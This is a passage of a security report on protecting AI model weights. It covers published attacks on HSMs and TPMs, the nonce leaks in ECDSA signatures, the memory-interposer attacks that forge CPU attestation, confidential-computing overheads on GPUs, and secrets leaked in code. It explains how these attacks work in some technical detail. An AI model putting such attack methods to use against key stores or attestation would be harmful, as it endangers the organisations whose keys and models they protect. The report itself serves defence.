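The device itself has to enforce these rules. In secgroup's *APDU-level attacks on crypto tokens*, researchers bypassed the PKCS #11 software on the computer and sent low-level commands straight to smart cards and tokens, which avoided some restrictions that existed only in that software. They also saw sensitive keys and PINs crossing the connection in plaintext. A buyer should therefore ask the manufacturer where each restriction is enforced, because an intruder who controls the server can replace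 any software on it.

### Taking over a certified HSM

Model checking assumes that the firmware follows the rules in the model, so it can't find a programming error that lets an attacker replace the firmware's instructions. In 2019, the security team at Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency hardware wallets, demonstrated such an attack on a commercial HSM.

Bedrune and Campana targeted a card that fits inside a server, has its components under epoxy resin, and is certified to FIPS 140-2 level 3. They assumed that the attacker controlled the server and could send commands to the card, but had no login for it. A dishonest administrator or an intruder who has taken over the server could realistically be in this position.

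Ledger's *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019) describes how researchers began by studying their own HSM card. The manufacturer let customers add programs to the card, so the researchers installed tools for examining its memory and files. The paper reports that the firmware used a 2009 version of Linux and that the main program ran with full administrative rights. That program also handled outside requests, so one error in it could give an attacker control of the whole card.

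They then used fuzzing, which means sending a program many slightly damaged messages and watching for crashes. They concentrated on commands the card accepted before login. They found 14 flaws and turned one into a reliable way to run their own code on the card without a password. Next they disabled the password check, logged in as an administrator and installed a malicious program.

The card encrypted its sensitive keys under a single master key. With their own code running on the card, Bedrune and Campana could read that master key, copy the card's storage and decrypt every key on another computer. Marking a key unextractable did not protect it, because they controlled the firmware that enforced that setting.

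They also bypassed the signature check on firmware updates and installed a backdoor that reinstalled itself after genuine updates. The backdoor could make the random-number generator predictable, so keys created later would also be insecure. If an attacker did this before a key ceremony, the participants could follow every step correctly and still produce a key the attacker could guess.

The manufacturer fixed the flaws with a firmware update, which protects uninfected cards but may not remove an existing infection. The card didn't check its firmware's signature at start-up, and an attacker could reinstall an older, vulnerable version. An owner who suspected infection would be safer replacing the card and creating new keys.

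Ledger's researchers did not name the product. Surdhar (2019), in *Entrust response to SSTIC HSM security vulnerability*, wrote that Thales/Gemalto had disclosed working with Ledger and had fixed the problems. Surdhar was chief security officer at Entrust, a competitor, and said that Entrust's nShield HSMs were not vulnerable because, among other reasons, they load only signed firmware, don't allow a return to vulnerable versions and run customers' programs separately from the core. These protections are sensible, but this description of them comes from the manufacturer.

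The level 3 certificate evidently did not prevent these flaws. Bedrune and Campana noted that HSM certification concentrates on hardware attacks and asked how well it covers software. But they examined only one model and cautioned that security could vary widely between manufacturers.

Cost is one reason for the lack of independent studies. Bedrune and Campana quote prices from $9,500 to $29,500 for three unnamed HSMs. Researchers rarely publish failed attacks, so the public results can't show how often attacks on HSMs succeed.

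They also don't include a controlled comparison with software vaults, but the design suggests that an HSM makes the attack much harder for someone who already has full control of a server. That control is usually enough to read a software vault's keys. Ledger's researchers started with it and still needed weeks of reverse engineering and a previously unknown flaw to compromise the HSM completely.

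### Weak keys and leaky signatures

Three other attacks recovered keys without taking over the firmware. Each exploited a fault in a cryptographic routine that evaluators had missed. The affected products' certificates included some under Common Criteria, an international scheme that rates how thoroughly a laboratory has evaluated a product, from EAL 1 to EAL 7.

| Attack | Products | Access needed | Keys recovered | Certification | Remedy |
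|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA (2017) | Infineon chips in identity cards, tokens and TPMs | The public key only | RSA private keys | FIPS 140-2 and EAL 5+ on some devices | Software updates and new keys |
| TPM-Fail (2019) | Intel's firmware TPM and an STMicroelectronics TPM chip | Software on the computer, or a fast network connection to it | Elliptic-curve signing keys | EAL 4+ on the STMicroelectronics chip | Firmware updates |
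| EUCLEAK (2024) | Infineon chips, including the one in the YubiKey 5 | The device itself, with its case open | Elliptic-curve signing keys | About 80 high-level Common Criteria evaluations | New cryptographic software; replacement of older YubiKeys |

ROCA affected RSA, whose security depends on the difficulty of finding the two large primes behind a public key. Infineon's library saved time by choosing primes of a special form:

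p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

Here M is the product of many small primes, and only k and a are random. This limits the primes the formula can generate. For example, if M were 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, a large random prime could leave any of 48 remainders when divided by M, but Infineon's formula would allow only 12. For a 2,048-bit key, the library used the first 126 primes, and the formula allowed only a tiny fraction of the possible remainders.

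This pattern also appears in the public key, so a quick test can identify vulnerable keys. An attacker can then guess part of the information about a and use a known mathematical method to find the rest. The researchers estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would cost $20,000 to $40,000 in computing time. The attack does not require access to the chip, so resin and tamper sensors do not prevent it.

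The Czech research group CRoCS, which found the flaw, traces it in *ROCA* to certified devices dating back to at least 2012. Major manufacturers, including Microsoft, Google and Lenovo, released software updates. Updates can't repair existing keys, so CERT-EU told organisations in *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) to test their keys and replace the vulnerable ones.

TPM-Fail and EUCLEAK both exploited ECDSA, a common elliptic-curve method for digital signatures. Each signature needs a fresh random number, also called a nonce. Unlike an AES-GCM nonce, this one must stay secret. Someone who learns it can calculate the private key d from a single signature:

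d = (s × nonce − h) ÷ r, modulo n

The signature contains r and s, h is a hash of the signed message, and n is public, so the nonce is the only missing value.

In TPM-Fail, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues measured how long TPMs took to sign messages and found that signing was slightly faster when the nonce began with several zeros. Each fast signature reveals only a few bits of its nonce, but an attacker who collects many of them can recover the signing key by solving a small lattice problem. A local attacker needed 4 to 20 minutes to recover a key from Intel's TPM. The researchers also recovered a VPN server's key over a fast network in about five hours.

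An intruder could use TPM-Fail to extract the key that identifies a server to a KMS and then impersonate that server from another machine, so shutting the server down would not end the attack.

In EUCLEAK, Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab measured electromagnetic signals from an opened YubiKey while it signed messages. The duration of one step of the calculation depended on the nonce, a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 14 years. The measurements took a few minutes with about $11,000 of equipment, though developing the attack required considerable expertise.

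EUCLEAK also affected older firmware on the YubiHSM 2, including its FIPS version, and again put elliptic-curve keys at risk. These three attacks could expose keys that sign firmware, identify servers or authorise releases, but none of them recovers an AES wrapping key.

### Physical attacks in 2025 and 2026

A different attack in 2025 targeted Entrust's nShield Connect, a network appliance made up of a server with a separate HSM card inside. Entrust's *Understanding the nShield Connect Appliance Security Advisory, published August 28, 2025* explains that penetration testers got into the server through a USB port on the front. According to the company, they didn't reach the HSM card or its keys.

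INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59703* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also reports that someone could remove the case's tamper label and screws undamaged and reach the internal parts without leaving evidence. NVD's *CVE-2025-59702*, in the US vulnerability database, adds that a nearby attacker with elevated privileges could falsify tamper events. An owner who relied on the label and the tamper record could therefore miss an intrusion.

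Entrust released a software update that blocks the USB attack and said it had received no reports of anyone using the attack against customers. The update is important even if the keys stayed safe, because an attacker who controls the appliance's server is in much the same position as Ledger's researchers were when they began their attack, and only the HSM card still protects the keys.

*Hello Again* (2026) describes an attack on Winbond flash-memory chips, which include a protected counter meant to stop an attacker from restoring an old state. The researchers caused a brief fault that made a chip reveal its session authentication key in about one second. They could then forge counter values and use this weakness to guess PINs for Windows Hello, Microsoft's login system. They believe only a new hardware version can fix the leak. These chips are not HSMs, but the attack shows that a security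 system can fail through a cheap component outside its main processor.

Attackers who have physical access to a device often still break into it through its software. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) reviewed ten studies of car electronics. In seven, the attacker gained control through a debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update mechanism. In three, the attacker recovered a key by measuring physical signals during a cryptographic calculation. Ledger's attack on an HSM also depended on firmware and interface flaws, so buyers should examine update and debugging functions as closely as the physical casing. But the car researchers all had the equipment in their possession, which is much harder to achieve with an HSM in a guarded data centre.

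RAND judged that skilled state actors can penetrate physical hardware protection, though this is based on expert opinion rather than a published test on HSMs. The judgement is plausible because a state agency can spend far more than the public researchers did, buy many identical devices to practise on and keep its methods secret.

If an HSM goes missing, a developer that expects such attackers should assume the wrapping key has leaked, even if the device was certified at level 3. The developer should respond without waiting for evidence that someone has opened the case.

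## Releasing keys to AI accelerators: attestation, costs and tested attacks

An HSM can protect a wrapping key, but servers still have to decrypt the weights to run a model. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights in a hardware-isolated area, often called a trusted execution environment. The key service can withhold the data key until it receives attestation, which is signed evidence of the server's hardware and software.

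Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that under this arrangement a cloud provider runs the chip, a processor manufacturer secures it, and the customer controls the data. A developer that rents accelerators therefore no longer has to trust the provider's administrators with its weights, but it does have to trust the chip manufacturers and anyone who can physically reach the machines.

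### Attested key release step by step

Suppose a rented server needs to load a checkpoint. It can download the encrypted file over any network, but it has to get the data key from a key broker, which checks the server's evidence first:

1. The broker sends the server a challenge, a random number that it will accept only once.
2. The program in the isolated environment creates a temporary pair of public and private keys.
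3. The CPU measures the environment by computing a hash of the software it loaded. It signs a report containing this measurement, the challenge and a hash of the temporary public key. The GPU signs a second report about its own firmware and settings.
4. The broker checks both signatures, traces them to the manufacturers' certificates, and confirms that nobody has revoked those certificates.
5. The broker compares the measurements with the developer's policy for that model.
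6. If everything matches, the broker has the HSM unwrap the data key, then seals it by encrypting it under the temporary public key.
7. The program opens the sealed data key, decrypts the weights inside the environment, and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted link.

Products differ in the details. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes much the same exchange for the Weight Custody Manifest, which the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026. Each check rules out a different attack:

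| Check | What it rules out | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh challenge | Replaying a report recorded from an honest server | A server that answers live with a forged report |
| Measurement | Altered software | A flaw in the approved software |
| Signatures and certificates | A program that imitates a protected chip | A signing key that someone has extracted from a real chip |
| Revocation | Chips and firmware with known problems | A compromise that nobody has reported |
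| Policy decision | A genuine server loading a model it has no permission to run | A policy that permits too much |
| Sealing the data key | Theft of the key by the host or on the network | Theft of the decrypted weights from memory |

A measurement identifies software but doesn't show that it is secure. If the approved serving program has a flaw that lets users read its memory, the broker will still release the key to it. Each update also changes the measurement, so a developer that updates weekly has to approve 52 new values a year. It also has to withdraw the old ones, because otherwise an attacker could start an old version with a known flaw and pass the check. Anyone who can add a value to the approved list can in effect release the key, so adding one should require the same two-person approval as changing an HSM's access policy.

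The broker also needs to verify that the CPU and GPU reports come from the same machine. Otherwise, an attacker could combine a forged CPU report with a genuine GPU report from another machine.

### What the chips encrypt

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation. In this mode, the GPU works with an isolated virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, and the two encrypt the traffic between them. The next generation, Blackwell, added encryption for NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, which matters for large models because the GPUs exchange intermediate results at every step. In January 2026, NVIDIA announced that its Rubin generation would extend the protection across the CPUs, GPUs and NVLink connections of a whole rack.

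Two recent papers disagree about whether model weights are encrypted in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in the introduction to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that they are. According to *CloakLM*, Hopper and Blackwell only control who may read that memory and leave its contents in plaintext. *CloakLM* is probably right. Asad and Grunseid's detailed list of encrypted boundaries leaves out GPU memory, and they found that calculations ran at almost full speed, which would be surprising if the GPU had to decrypt the weights each time it read them. An attacker who could probe the memory inside the GPU package might therefore read the weights directly.

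Google and Amazon make their own accelerators. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models in enclaves based on its TPUs. Google built that service to keep users' data private from its own staff, which is a different task from letting outside developers control the keys to their model weights. Amazon's Trainium chips run in servers based on its Nitro system, which Amazon says gives its staff no way to read customers' memory. In 2024, Amazon said it planned to offer an encrypted path into Trainium2 that works with customers' own keys. Before relying on either chip, developers would need to know which memories and connections it encrypts today, and whether a key broker can check the accelerator itself or only its server.

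### Measured costs for inference

Asad and Grunseid measured how much confidential computing slows a server with two Intel Xeon processors and eight Blackwell B200 GPUs. They ran each task on the same machine with and without the protection. In their inference tests with real models, the loss of speed ranged from nothing measurable to about 48 per cent, depending mainly on the software.

The CPU controls a GPU by submitting small programs called kernels. With the protection on, each submission took about 12 microseconds longer because it passed through an encrypted channel. A language model generates text in steps, and one common program made about 185 submissions per step. The added delays total about 2.2 milliseconds per step, close to the measured slowdown of 2.28 milliseconds. With eight requests running at once, the program produced about a third fewer tokens per second.

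The CPU can avoid most of this slowdown by recording a sequence of kernels and submitting it as one unit. In a simplified test with 181 kernels per step, submitting kernels individually made protected steps take 2.41 times as long as unprotected ones. Submitting the kernels together reduced the difference to 4 per cent.

A second software problem affected the standard version of SGLang, another program for running language models. SGLang normally copies finished tokens back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next step, but the protection forced the GPU to wait for each copy. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker, which almost eliminated the delay.

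| Model | GPUs | Requests at once | Conditions | Tokens per second lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 64 | Standard SGLang | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 | 1 to 32 | Modified SGLang | Under 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 8 | 32 | Modified SGLang, 2,048-token answers | 2.8 to 3.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4 | 32 | Modified SGLang, 2,048-token answers | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | 32 | Modified SGLang, 256-token answers | 14.4% |

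The last three rows differ mainly because of NVLink. GPUs exchange the most data while they process the prompt, and encryption slows this exchange. A long answer spreads that delay over many tokens. Using four GPUs instead of eight also reduces the traffic between them, and four GPUs still ran this model at 94 per cent of the speed of eight.

To match the output of 1,000 unprotected servers, a developer would have to add about 31 servers with good settings, which lose 3 per cent of output, but about 640 with bad settings, which lose 39 per cent.

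The paired method makes these results fairly convincing for this one machine, but both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which publishes attestation software and benefits if the overhead looks low. They also assumed the system was secure and did not measure how long attestation takes at start-up. *CloakLM* cites latency overheads of 10 to 20 per cent from earlier work. A service that mostly gives short answers could easily see overheads in that range, so developers should measure their own workload before planning capacity.

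### Training and models that span several servers

Protection slows training more because GPUs exchange data throughout each step. On the same eight GPUs, Asad and Grunseid found that confidential computing made training steps 13 per cent longer for a 41-billion-parameter model using 16-bit numbers and 24 per cent longer for the same model using 8-bit numbers. Steps were 11 per cent longer for a 43-billion-parameter model of a different design. They did not report batch sizes. With a 13 per cent increase, a 90-day training run would take almost 102 days.

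These tests used only one server, while a leading model trains on thousands of GPUs in many servers. Training clusters normally let network cards read and write GPU memory directly. NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks this, so data must go through the CPU at both ends, over the slower encrypted path. Asad and Grunseid expected this to make large deployments harder but did not measure the effect.

This gap in the evidence also affects inference with the largest models. A B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, so a two-terabyte model needs at least 11 of them, more than an eight-GPU server holds. The same model compressed to four bits per weight would need about 500 GB and fit on one server.

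Loading, which happens only when a program starts, also becomes slower. If 16 GPUs each load 125 GB of the two-terabyte model, loading would take about 2.4 seconds at the unprotected speed Asad and Grunseid measured, and between 12 and 36 seconds at the protected speeds across their tests.

TDISP, a new connection standard, would let GPUs and network cards exchange data directly within the protected environment. Asad and Grunseid expect it to remove much of this detour, but their system did not yet support it.

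### Physical attacks on server memory

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that read or altered protected data by placing a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a server's memory module and its socket. The attacks affected three widely used technologies: Intel's SGX, which isolates a single program, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which isolate a whole virtual machine.

| Attack | Memory type | Equipment cost | What researchers read or forged |
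|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | A signing key that let them forge SGX attestation |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Secrets in memory that SGX and SEV-SNP protect |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | A signing key that let them forge SGX and TDX attestation, and signing keys inside an AMD virtual machine |

WireTap, TEE.fail and Battering RAM all depend on how current server processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for having organisations vouch for their machines, explains that if a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted result is identical. Someone watching the memory connection can see when a value repeats and gradually learn which encrypted value corresponds to which plaintext. WireTap and TEE.fail used this method. Battering RAM instead made several memory addresses point to the same physical location, so data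 written through one address could be read or replaced through another.

An earlier version of SGX for personal computers resisted these attacks because its encryption changed with every write, but it protected only 512 MB of memory. Intel switched to the simpler method to protect up to a terabyte, which servers need.

The WireTap attack took less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. The researchers used a forged attestation to join a blockchain's test network and received a secret from which the network derives its keys.

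TEE.fail matters more for AI because it works on newer DDR5 memory and therefore on the processors that NVIDIA's confidential mode relies on. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built the *TEE.fail* interposer from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attack also requires control of the server's operating system, which a dishonest owner or administrator would already have.

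Researchers extracted the key that authenticates an Intel processor's attestation reports from a machine that Intel's system still rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign false reports on any computer. They then presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from someone else's GPU as their own and ran a language-model application without protection, while the attestation checks still passed. They did not have to break into the GPU because the software they tested relied on the CPU to show which GPU belonged to which server.

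An attacker could buy one suitable server, extract its signing key at home, and forge a report showing the developer's approved software, all without entering the developer's data centre. A key broker that accepts any genuine Intel processor would then release the data key to the attacker.

Chuang and colleagues describe a defence in which the broker releases keys only to specific processors in physically secure locations. A developer that owns its servers can record each processor's identity during installation, while one that rents them needs the provider to supply the list of identities and keep it accurate. The defence stops an attacker with a server at home, but not a technician who can install an interposer in a listed machine.

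The manufacturers don't plan to fix the problem in current products. Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025) its position that physical attacks of this kind are outside the scope of its protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not providing a mitigation. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that a software update can't change the memory encryption in its current CPUs. *TEE Anchor* concluded in September 2026 that waiting for a robust hardware fix was still unrealistic.

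*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a later attack that used software alone, without an interposer, to extract a secret seed from AMD's Milan server processors, which date from 2021. The processor derives its attestation keys from this seed. A firmware update normally gives the processor a new attestation key, but someone with the seed can calculate that key too, so updating doesn't restore trust in the affected chip. A broker can avoid this particular problem by refusing all Milan processors.

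*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, lists other published attacks that used voltage faults and malicious interrupts. Developers should therefore plan for further attacks on attestation and be able to quickly change which processors their broker accepts.

### How far developers should rely on it

In a 2024 post about secure AI infrastructure, OpenAI argued for using confidential computing to keep weights encrypted until they reach the GPU, so that an intruder who took over the host or storage system could not read them. It also wanted each GPU to have its own cryptographic identity, so that a developer could encrypt a model for a particular group of GPUs. In 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published research on confidential inference, which aims to protect both model weights and users' prompts by decrypting them only in attested environments.

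Other experts also consider the work important. *AI Security Priorities* asked more than 20 leaders and specialists to rank possible projects. Confidential computing for weights, code and data came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. The rankings show what the experts want the field to develop, not that existing products are good enough. Pattern Labs, now Irregular, also helped write this agenda and sells security services to AI developers.

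Thiergart and colleagues give two reasons why current products fall short of SL5. First, commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Second, Blackwell relies on the CPU's protected environment to isolate its memory and check its code, so an attacker who defeats the CPU's protection can also undermine the GPU's. TEE.fail supports both reasons.

Under one proposal, the accelerator would protect itself even if an attacker controlled the whole server. It would store its own keys, cut off the server's access to the accelerator's memory before decrypting anything, and encrypt the results before restoring access. It would also resist physical tampering and run only signed code.

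Signed code isn't enough, because a compromised server might combine approved operations in a harmful order. For example, if one operation copies a block of memory and another sends a result to the user, together they could send out part of the weights. The accelerator would therefore also have to check the sequence, or run only larger pre-checked programs that can't leak data when combined.

Confidential computing still helps against an intruder who takes over a server remotely, or an administrator who can log in but can't enter the data centre. If an attacker can open the server, the developer has to rely mainly on guards, cameras, locked racks and careful control of who repairs the machines.

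### Ascend-CC's self-protecting accelerator

Thiergart and colleagues mention *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) as a promising research design. It changes the firmware of a Huawei AI accelerator so that the accelerator needs no protected environment in the CPU. The developer and the user each agree on a separate key with the accelerator, so the server handles only encrypted weights, prompts and answers.

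When the server asks the accelerator to run the model, the accelerator:

1. removes the server's access to the relevant memory;
2. checks that the operations and their order match the sequence approved by the developer;
3. decrypts the weights and the prompt;
4. runs the model and encrypts the answer with the user's key;
5. lets the server read only the encrypted answer.

The accelerator starts decrypting only after it has confirmed the first step, so an interruption at the wrong moment can't expose the plaintext. The accelerator also blocks the debugging commands that engineers normally use to inspect its memory.

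Dhar and colleagues tested the design on one Ascend 910A with 32 GB of memory, running one request at a time. Inference took 0.028 per cent longer for an 8-billion-parameter model with a prompt of about 2,000 tokens. For a 125-million-parameter model, it took 0.91 per cent longer with a prompt of that length and 16 per cent longer with a 50-token prompt. Loading the smaller model took 50 to 71 per cent longer.

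These results are encouraging but cover only a small system. A two-terabyte model would need at least 63 such accelerators, and the experiments did not include encrypted traffic between them. The security analysis is informal and leaves out side channels, such as a chip's timing or power use. Dhar and colleagues argue that physical access to the server doesn't help an attacker, because all data entering or leaving the accelerator is encrypted. That argument covers an interposer (a device inserted into the connection) but not an attacker who opens the chip package.

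A key broker for this design would check the accelerator's own signature, so forging an Intel report, as in TEE.fail, would not help an attacker. An attacker who extracted the accelerator's identity key could still impersonate it. Developers also can't add the design to accelerators they already own, because these accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer. One of the eight models tested had 125 million parameters and the other seven had more than 6 billion, but most of today's leading models are far larger.

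### Making stolen weights harder to use

*CloakLM* instead tries to make copied memory difficult to understand. Programs usually store each layer of a model in one large, continuous block and load them in a predictable order. An attacker who copies the raw memory, or records the traffic between the CPU and GPU, can use this regularity to reconstruct the model.

*CloakLM* disrupts this in three ways. It limits the spare capacity on the CPU–GPU connection that an attacker could use to copy data, shuffles weights within and between layers, and scatters the pieces across the GPU's physical memory. The serving program keeps a map of where the pieces are, so it can still run the model at close to normal speed. The method needs no special hardware and works on servers without confidential computing, which are most of the servers that run models today, according to the paper.

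The weights remain in plaintext. Their protection depends on keeping the map secret and on how hard it is to reorder the pieces without it. An attacker who takes over the operating system or the serving program can read the map, and *CloakLM* explicitly doesn't defend against this. Its stated goal is to make theft harder, not to keep the weights secret. It may be worth adding to a rented server, but it isn't a substitute for encrypting the weights under a key the attacker doesn't have.

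Wang and colleagues point out that an enclave protects a model only while the model stays inside it. Their method, AdaLoc, is meant to protect a model even after a thief has copied it, by removing a small set of important weights and treating them as a key. Without these weights, an image classifier with 100 categories was right only 1.02 per cent of the time, about as good as guessing.

AdaLoc could help if a thief copies the locked file but not the missing weights. An authorised server must restore those weights to run the model, so a thief who reads that server's memory gets the complete version. Wang and colleagues tested image classifiers and fairly small language models, so their results may not carry over to models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

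### What the Weight Custody Manifest tests

The Weight Custody Manifest is an attempt to standardise attested key release for developers whose customers want to run a model on their own infrastructure, for example in a cloud that stays within one country. The developer signs a list of conditions, and the broker releases the key only to an environment that meets them. The developer can withdraw access later if the conditions change, but this can't recover weights already copied in plaintext.

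OPAQUE published the specification as a preview, along with reference software and 91 tests in four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10 tests. According to Help Net Security, all 91 check the software's logic, using artificial certificates in place of the manufacturers' real ones. They can show, for example, whether the software makes the right decision when a piece of evidence doesn't match, but they don't check GPU signatures.

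The public demonstration is similarly limited because it runs the broker and the protected program together in one ordinary Python process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. Developers can use it to learn how the exchange works, but not to test whether a particular server is secure.

OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers hosted by Microsoft and Google. It reports that two independently built versions of the software produced identical output for 5,948 files. These results suggest the protocol can work on real equipment and that its rules are clear enough to implement consistently. They come from the company that created the standard and don't measure resistance to attack.

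Help Net Security notes that a valid signature can't show whether it came from an authorised chip or from an attacker who has extracted the chip's key. OPAQUE refers users to the research on physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved the problem. This weakness matters especially for the standard's intended use, because a customer who runs the model on its own servers can open those servers without asking anyone.

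A developer considering such a deployment should test the exact machines the customer plans to use and release keys only to those processors. The developer also needs some assurance about who can reach the machines, such as regular inspections or a data centre run by a third party. If the customer can't offer that, the developer should send only models whose theft it could tolerate.

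## Keys in source code and environment variables: what scans have found

An HSM or KMS unwraps a data key for any program that presents the right credentials. Many programs hold those credentials as secrets, which are values that grant access, such as keys, passwords or access tokens. Developers often store secrets in source code or in environment variables, which are named settings that the operating system gives a program when it starts. This is convenient, but secrets leak from both places. Researchers and security companies have scanned public code for leaked secrets for about a decade. Their scans show how common the mistake is, but they mostly cover public material, and many count strings that look like keys without checking whether they work.

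### How a key escapes from source code

A developer testing a program may paste a storage key into the code because that is the quickest way to make it run. Every copy of that code then includes the key.

Most developers keep their code in Git, which records each saved change as a commit. If someone commits a key and later deletes it, the current files no longer contain it, but anyone who downloads the repository (the project's files and their history) can still find it in the earlier commit. On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, users can fork a repository, which copies it to their own account. Commits from a fork can remain accessible after the owner deletes the fork.

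Keys also escape in files that developers make from their code:

- A container image bundles a program with the other software it needs. Docker, the most common container system, builds an image in layers, each of which records the changes from the one before. If one layer adds a key file and the next deletes it, the file is still in the first layer.
- A notebook, the kind of document in which many machine-learning researchers write and run code, saves the results along with the code. A key that a researcher prints once while fixing a fault stays in the saved file.
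- A phone app or installable package contains any key that its developer built in. Users can unpack the software and search it.

The owner of a leaked key has to revoke it, because deleting it from the file leaves any copies working.

### How a key escapes from an environment variable

A program normally passes its environment variables to every program it starts. A training job might start a dozen data-loading processes, a compression tool and a script that reports progress. All of them receive any storage key held in those variables, although perhaps only the data loaders need it. If an attacker has tampered with the progress script, the script can read the key without breaking into anything else. On Linux, other programs running under the same user account can usually read the variables too, through a system file.

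Environment variables can also be exposed outside the machine. A crash-reporting tool may attach all of them to an error report, and a web program in debugging mode may display them to a visitor. If a build script prints its settings, they end up in a log that many employees can open. Build services mask known secrets in their logs, but the filter can miss a key that the script has encoded or split across two lines. These services also store secrets for many customers, which made the 2023 breach at the build service CircleCI so serious.

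The Internet Engineering Task Force's draft *Workload Identity* (2026) generally discourages using environment variables to deliver the credentials that identify production programs, because debugging, logging, process inspection and monitoring tools commonly expose them. It also notes that nobody can change a variable after the program has started. A 90-day training run that doesn't restart would therefore use the same key throughout. A program can instead read its credential from a file, which has its own access permissions and can be updated by the platform while the program runs.

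### The Twelve-Factor case for environment variables

Despite these weaknesses, many developers learned to use environment variables to improve security. The best-known argument for this comes from the Twelve-Factor App, a set of guidelines that developers at the cloud platform Heroku published in 2011. Its section *III. Config* recommends keeping credentials out of the code because they are part of a program's configuration, which differs between testing and production while the code stays the same. The section's test is whether a team could publish its code at any moment without exposing a credential.

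The guidelines recommend environment variables over configuration files because developers can easily commit a file by mistake. These variables also work the same way across programming languages and operating systems, and a team can change them without editing the code.

This argument holds for the repository and everything made from it, because a key that was never in the code can't be in the history, a fork or a package. A newsletter article, *It's been a while since the Twelve-Factor App was created*, still calls environment variables a great solution for most teams, partly because replacing a secret takes only a new value and a restart. It adds that a service that can't tolerate an interruption needs a period when both the old and new secrets work.

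The argument doesn't cover the running program, because the guidelines don't discuss who can read its variables. It is also weaker when the variables come from a file. Many developers keep the values in a file named .env, which they can commit as easily as any other configuration file. Others write a variable into a container image and then share the image.

Environment variables are therefore clearly better than keys in code, and probably good enough for a test database password, but they are a poor place for a credential that can open a developer's unreleased models. The Twelve-Factor project is updating its guidelines, and one contributor wants them to include an alternative to stored credentials.

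### Two academic scans

In *How Bad Can It Git?*, Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019) carried out the first large study of secrets on GitHub. They looked for 15 types of API key, which a program uses to call an online service, and four types of private key. All 19 have formats that rarely occur by chance. For example, an Amazon access key ID begins with AKIA.

Researchers queried GitHub's search function every half hour for nearly six months, starting in October 2017, and separately scanned a snapshot of 2.3 billion files. They then discarded strings that contained English words or patterns such as "XXXX", or whose characters were unusually repetitive. This left 201,642 different secrets.

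Meli and colleagues examined a sample of 240 secrets by hand and estimated that 89 per cent of all the secrets were sensitive, meaning the owner had exposed them by accident and was at risk. The rest included keys that developers publish for testing. The researchers never tried a key, because using one could have cost its owner money or exposed private data.

Newly committed files appeared in GitHub's search results after a median of 20 seconds, so an attacker running the same search could have a key before its owner noticed the mistake. After 16 days, 81 per cent of the secrets were still in the current version of the code. None of the owners who had deleted a secret but kept the repository had removed the secret from the repository's history. Experienced developers leaked secrets about as often as others, which suggests that training alone won't solve the problem.

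These figures are now mainly of historical interest. GitHub has since introduced Push Protection, which blocks many recognisable keys before they become public.

Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets Revealed in Container Images*, did a similar search of 337,171 images. Most came from Docker Hub, the main public collection, and the others from 8,076 registries left open to the internet. Patterns for cloud-service keys matched 74,460 different strings in the image files, but only 2,880 passed the filtering checks. The most frequent match was an example key from Amazon's documentation, which appeared 291,949 times.

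After filtering, 8.5 per cent of the container images contained at least one likely secret. Together they held 52,107 private keys and 3,158 API secrets, of which 73 were in environment variables. That is a small share, but an attacker can read an image's variables from a short settings file without downloading the image.

Dahlmanns and colleagues didn't try the API secrets either. They could check the private keys without logging in anywhere, because a server sends the matching public key to anyone who connects. They found 275,269 servers that relied on 740 of the leaked keys. This is stronger evidence than a pattern match because it proves that those keys were in use. They chose images through search terms, though, so their 8.5 per cent figure may not hold for Docker Hub as a whole.

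### GitGuardian's count for 2025

The largest scan comes from GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding and managing secrets and so benefits if the problem looks serious. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34 per cent more than in 2024. But public commits rose by 43 per cent, to 1.94 billion, so the rate fell from almost 16 secrets per thousand commits to just under 15. By that measure, developers became slightly more careful. GitGuardian says 54 per cent of active developers made their first GitHub commit that year.

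The total also depends on the filter used to remove false alarms. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites GitGuardian's earlier figure of 23.8 million secrets for 2024. The company has since applied a stricter filter to its older data and lowered the figure to about 21 million, so roughly a tenth of the earlier total was probably false alarms.

The 28.65 million are not all working keys. For formats with a distinctive structure, GitGuardian counts the string without any further check. It gives the number of keys that worked only for some smaller collections:

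| Where GitGuardian looked | Secrets found | Shown to work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
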